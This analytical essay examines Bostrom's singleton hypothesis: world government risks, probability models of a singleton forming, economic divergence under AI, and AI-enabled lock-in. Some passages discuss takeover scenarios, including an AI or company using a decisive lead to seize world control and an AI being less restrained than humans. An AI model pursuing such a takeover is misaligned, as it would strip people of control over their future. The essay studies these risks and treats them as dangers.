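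Bostrom replied by letter that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government will begin democratically, so the real danger is that it decays later, when no free country is left outside it. Their disagreement depends on whether someone could seize the world by force. Bostrom thinks a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might make that possible, while Caplan doubts that the discoverer could keep it secret long enough. A democratic singleton might be the best protection against a tyrant if Bostrom is right, but it creates most of the danger it is meant to prevent if Caplan is.

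*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, stresses that to become permanent, a regime would need to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. These requirements are a good reason to doubt that a national dictatorship could become permanent. They are a weaker reason to doubt it of a world government that turned totalitarian, because that government would already dominate the world and have no outside competition.

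A singleton could be disastrous without being cruel. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. The movement might permanently stop technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In another scenario, technology keeps advancing, but an intolerant world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions allows only a small part of the good that was possible. Bostrom considered a permanent halt to progress much less likely than extinction, but gave a substantial probability to an advanced civilization achieving very little of what it could.

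Even a well-meaning singleton would have drawbacks. Some kinds would add layers of bureaucracy, and Bostrom leaves open whether the gains from coordination would outweigh them. Creating a singleton by force could be especially dangerous if its opponents were powerful. He adds that preventing one can also have drawbacks and risks. For example, a state that attacked a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead might start the war it feared.

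### Diversity inside a singleton

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce these dangers by keeping a variety of societies within it. People could then move from one province to another, and a failing province could copy a successful one. This would restore some of what Caplan values in competition between governments, such as the pressure to treat citizens well so that they don't leave.

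Internal diversity protects well against mistakes in local policy but poorly against corruption at the top. A singleton can by definition defeat any internal challenge, so its provinces would stay independent only as long as the agency at the top allowed it. A bad agency would have a strong reason to close down the provinces that made it look bad.

The founders could try to put the guarantee beyond anyone's control, for instance by giving a superintelligent machine the sole task of protecting the provinces. Later governments would then be unable to abolish the provinces, but they would also be unable to correct any mistake the founders made in the machine's instructions.

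### Judging a particular proposal

The dangers differ so much from one kind of singleton to another that it makes more sense to judge particular proposals than singletons in general. It seems best to ask about the alternatives early, because a singleton may be impossible to undo:

1. Which coordination problem would it solve, and how bad would things become without a solution?
2. Could a treaty or better defences solve enough of the problem?
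3. Who would control the singleton, and what could anyone do if it turned bad?
4. What would it cost to create, and what would it cost to prevent?
5. Could the decision wait, or will a race or a decisive lead soon make it impossible to choose?

A fair comparison between a singleton and a multipolar world includes good and bad versions of both, weighted by how likely they are. An easy mistake is to compare a good singleton with a bad multipolar world, such as a wise world republic with a nuclear arms race, or to do the reverse and compare a world tyranny with the present in one of its better periods.

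Suppose a good singleton is worth 100 and the multipolar world, averaged over its possible outcomes, is worth 60. If a bad singleton is worth 0, creating a singleton makes sense when the chance that it will be good is above 60%. If a bad singleton is worth −100, because permanent tyranny is worse than having no future at all, the chance must be above 80%. Caplan's estimate of a 25% risk of lasting totalitarianism under a single world government leaves at most a 75% chance of a good singleton. A 75% chance would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

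## How to judge whether a singleton is likely

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that "Earth-originating intelligent life will (eventually) form a singleton". He calls this an open question and thinks it "more likely true than not". In a September 1998 post, he had proposed a much bolder singleton thesis, that a *permanent* singleton would form "in the non-distant future". The later version drops both the permanence and the deadline, so a singleton that formed 50,000 years from now and collapsed a century later would satisfy the hypothesis but not the thesis.

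### What "eventually" does to the odds

A small chance adds up if it has long enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any century without a singleton there is a 1% chance that one will form. The chance that at least one has formed after *n* centuries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Centuries | Chance of at least one singleton |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Someone who thinks a singleton very unlikely in the next thousand years can therefore still agree with Bostrom.

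Now suppose singletons also dissolve, at a rate of 2% per century. On average, one takes 100 centuries to form and lasts 50, so in the long run a singleton exists a third of the time. The hypothesis would be almost certain to come true, even though the world would have no singleton for most of its future.

The chance of a singleton forming may not stay constant, because extinction would end it and dispersal in space might. Settlers too far apart to affect one another could form several singletons but not one for everybody, and it is unclear whether several would make the hypothesis true. If the chance per century were 1% for a singleton and 1% for extinction or dispersal, the chance of ever getting a singleton would be 50%. If the chance of extinction or dispersal were 3%, the chance of ever getting a singleton would be 25%. Bostrom's opinion is therefore partly a judgment that a singleton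 will come before extinction or dispersal.

The rate could also be far higher in a century when superintelligence arrives than in the century before. Bostrom gives four arguments for expecting a singleton, and some are more informative about timing than others.

### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) and points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and global institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Assadi finds a similar pattern in the history of life, which went from single cells to many-celled organisms and then to animals living in groups. But he also notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

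That observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, since for most of history nobody had the technology to govern a planet. The trend is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A nation state can tax and police the cities it has absorbed, while most international organizations depend on their members' consent, so the latest steps on Bostrom's list differ in kind from the earlier ones. The number of sovereign states has also risen since 1945, mainly through decolonization. And a trend from many powers to a few could stop at two or three, because the last few have a strong reason to combine against whichever of them looks able to conquer the rest.

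Extrapolation is more convincing when it has a mechanism behind it, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt proposed one in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that people and groups want others to recognize their independent standing, and fight when they don't get that recognition. No higher authority can settle fights between states, so states keep improving their weapons and war becomes more destructive. Technology also makes it possible to organize larger states. Wendt thinks these pressures move the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state with a monopoly on legitimate organized violence. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, but says his argument doesn't depend on the guess.

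Kant expected history to end in a peaceful federation of republics, and Hegel in a world of nation states that could still go to war. Wendt thinks both stopped short of a world state partly because they did not foresee modern weapons. He compares the formation of a world state to a puppy growing into a dog. The puppy does not aim to become a dog, but it will unless disease or death prevents it.

The comparison shows where the argument is weak. We know what puppies become because we have seen many grow up, but there is only one international system and nobody has seen one mature. Death is also a serious possibility for the system, since the wars that are supposed to drive states together could destroy them first. Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project* that apart from death, very little lies beyond the power of human free will. Wendt allows that people's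 choices matter at every stage. He gives a good reason to expect continuing pressure towards a world state, but not to think that one is inevitable.

### Technologies that help and hinder

Bostrom expects surveillance, lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI to make some singletons easier to create, partly because control would take fewer resources. A government that wants to catch every conspirator can record people's conversations cheaply, but it needs many people to listen to the recordings, and some of them may side with the conspirators. AI could do the listening instead. Assadi adds that AI could also make important decisions and enforce the law.

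Cryptography makes a singleton less likely, because it lets people hide messages and money from the authorities. Bostrom limits this point to singletons that rely on strong central control. A world republic could probably tolerate private messages, as many states do now. It would have more trouble with a secret AI project on rented computers, which is much easier to hide than a weapons factory.

Some of these technologies would also make the alternatives to a singleton more workable. A world government could use reliable lie detectors to find rebels, but rival states could use them to check that treaties are being kept, and would then have less need of a world government. The list is therefore little help in estimating the odds of a singleton unless one also knows who will get each technology first and what they will use it for.

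### A decisive lead

A singleton could form much sooner if a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology gave one agency a decisive lead. Bostrom thinks the agency could defend that lead most firmly in the technologies essential to its security.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether this could happen with AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, but did not reach agreement. Yudkowsky thought that one project might build an AI that could improve its own design, like Bostrom's transcending upload, and that it might surpass the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations made in many places. Firms copy and buy these from one another, so a project working alone would struggle to outpace an economy full of rivals. He also pointed out that earlier jumps in growth, such as those from farming and industry, had not given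 any one group control of the world.

#### What the industrial revolution suggests

Assadi says the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15% to, "say, 95%". The 95% figure is too high. Britain's output rose from 1/99 of the rest of the world's to 15/85, a relative gain of about 17.5 times. The same gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Reaching 95% would take a gain of about 108 times, roughly six times as large as Britain's.

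Even Britain's gain may have been smaller than this. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a rise from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Applying each version of Britain's relative gain to a modern economy gives these results:

| Share of world output at the start | Share at the end, if Britain rose to 8% | Share at the end, if Britain rose to 15% |
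|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 76% |
| 25% | 74% | 85% |

None of these shares amounts to world domination, and Britain never ruled the world. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. But if one country became the only nuclear power able to block missiles, it might conquer the world without any economic lead.

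#### Whether a leader could pull away

Starting with more than half of world output could still be enough if growth keeps accelerating. Once AI and robots can do almost all work, a country can turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. A country that stays the same number of years ahead then has a growing lead in size. In an example from Forethought, one country's economy is 50% larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both countries later double their output every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

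The example treats each country as self-contained. In practice, countries that trade grow together, so the rest of the world could outgrow a leader with only a quarter of world output. The leader, or an alliance, therefore needs more than half. It must also stop others from copying its technology, which the post treats as the most serious obstacle. AI companies would want to sell their services to foreign firms, which have most of the world's factories and workers, and those sales would help other countries catch up. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid profitable trade and accept slower growth for a while. Forethought thinks this could happen if a US-led alliance set out to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power in a coup.

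Official American policy, by contrast, is to seek global dominance through technology exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes this policy and considers whether AI could separate leading countries from the rest, as industrialization did. Exports bring in money and influence, but they also spread the technology.

In the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic argued that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, the critic said, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the ordinary pace, and human engineers would still need months to take a new robot apart and learn how it worked. The post's author answered that the followers would have AI too, perhaps six months behind the best, and that it would speed up copying. The critic replied that AI six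 months behind might be hopelessly outclassed. Their disagreement depends largely on how fast progress becomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI researchers to be able to drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means four, a six-month lead equals about 12 years of ordinary progress, which is a large military advantage but perhaps not a decisive one against nuclear weapons.

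A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and began with factories and machines worth $1 trillion. To overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double that capital about once a month. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do almost all work, though it treated faster growth as more plausible in a later addition to its post. The government would also have strong reasons to step in long before the nine months ended.

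#### Who is ahead in 2026

No company seems to have such a lead yet. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, with Google close behind. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed ones. By November, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied for first, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees. The leader can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed an earlier OpenAI model ahead in mathematics and an Anthropic model ahead in software.

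These rankings cover released models, so a company could be further ahead in private. The rankings could also change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a report by the evaluation group METR to estimate that progress at Anthropic is already 1.7 times as fast as it used to be because of AI. They now think that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4% in even their most optimistic forecasting model.

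A company that moved at 1.7 times the old pace for a year, while its rivals stayed at the old pace, would gain about eight months on them. But rivals with nearly equal models can automate their research too, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI researcher. So far, several companies are close together and ideas spread quickly between them, which fits Hanson's side of the 2008 debate better than Yudkowsky's. But this evidence is not yet a fair test of Yudkowsky's argument, which is about what happens when AI does the research itself.

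#### From a lead to a singleton

An agency with a decisive lead might choose not to use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that the US lead over the Soviet Union was too small to be decisive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI would be less likely to hold back, because uncertainty and internal disagreements would restrain a machine with one clear goal much less than they can restrain a human organization.

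Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that the odds of a singleton depend heavily on how fast AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If this takes days or weeks, the first project to get there will probably have no serious rival. If it takes decades, several projects will probably get there at about the same time. Bostrom also considers how several superintelligent powers could form a singleton later, for instance by treaty. A slow transition would therefore count more against the 1998 thesis than against the 2006 hypothesis, which allows for a singleton that forms later.

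### Demand after a catastrophe

Bostrom also thinks support for a singleton could grow if problems such as arms races become more visible and only a singleton can solve them. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up. As evidence, he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of the world wars.

These two cases show that a catastrophe can lead states to create institutions they would not otherwise have accepted, but not that it can make the strongest states give up their independence. The United States never joined the League, and the founders of the UN gave the great powers a veto. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is an even harder case for Bostrom's argument. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with powers of inspection and no veto over punishments. The danger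 was obvious, but the Soviet Union refused the terms and a nuclear arms race followed.

A worse catastrophe might overcome this kind of distrust, or it might leave governments too weak or too frightened of each other to cooperate. The public might also demand only a treaty if that seemed to be enough. Bostrom allows that "enlightened resistance" could make a singleton less likely if its costs and risks outweighed its benefits.

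A world government might instead grow out of habits of cooperation, or out of a movement that nobody expects. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the whole of the Middle East and North Africa. That person would naturally have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. The example is a good reason not to rule out a voluntary world government just because no present institution looks likely to become one. But Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining than all of them. Nearly all would be enough for most purposes, but a single well-armed holdout would prevent a singleton.

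### Whether it would last

The 1998 thesis requires a singleton that forms early and is permanent. The 2006 hypothesis could be true even if the singleton did not last, because Bostrom treats lasting stability as a separate possibility.

Permanence is a very demanding standard. At the 2% risk of collapse per century in the earlier illustration, half of all singletons would collapse within about 3,400 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a singleton would need a risk of about 0.007% per century, or one in 14,000. No human government has come close to that. Assadi observes that a million years is a tiny fraction of the time before Earth stops supporting life.

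Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make such stability possible. Governments change partly because leaders die and their successors want something else. An AI doesn't have to age, and its owners could keep many copies in different places. They could also use error-correcting codes to protect its goals from damage, and compare it with older copies to check whether those goals had drifted. The three think an institution run this way and defended by AI could last for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up.

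The argument assumes that engineers can give an AI the intended goals, and that those goals will still make sense in situations nobody foresaw. It also does not rule out outside threats, such as an alien civilization. Within those limits, it is a serious reason to think that a future singleton could far outlast any past state.

A singleton can last even if its values change. For example, a world republic could keep its constitution for a million years while its voters changed their minds every decade. *What is lock in* reports a definition from Riedel that treats the two as separate conditions: values are locked in if there is an AI singleton and its values do not change.

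Permanence also changes the long-run odds. Suppose again that singletons form at 1% per century and dissolve at 2%, but that one in ten turns out to be permanent. On average, nine temporary singletons would come and go before a permanent one formed, after about 145,000 years. From then on a singleton would always exist, whereas if none were permanent, one would exist only a third of the time. But extinction is also permanent, and dispersal among the stars may be. If either came first, there would be no later chance to form a singleton for everyone.
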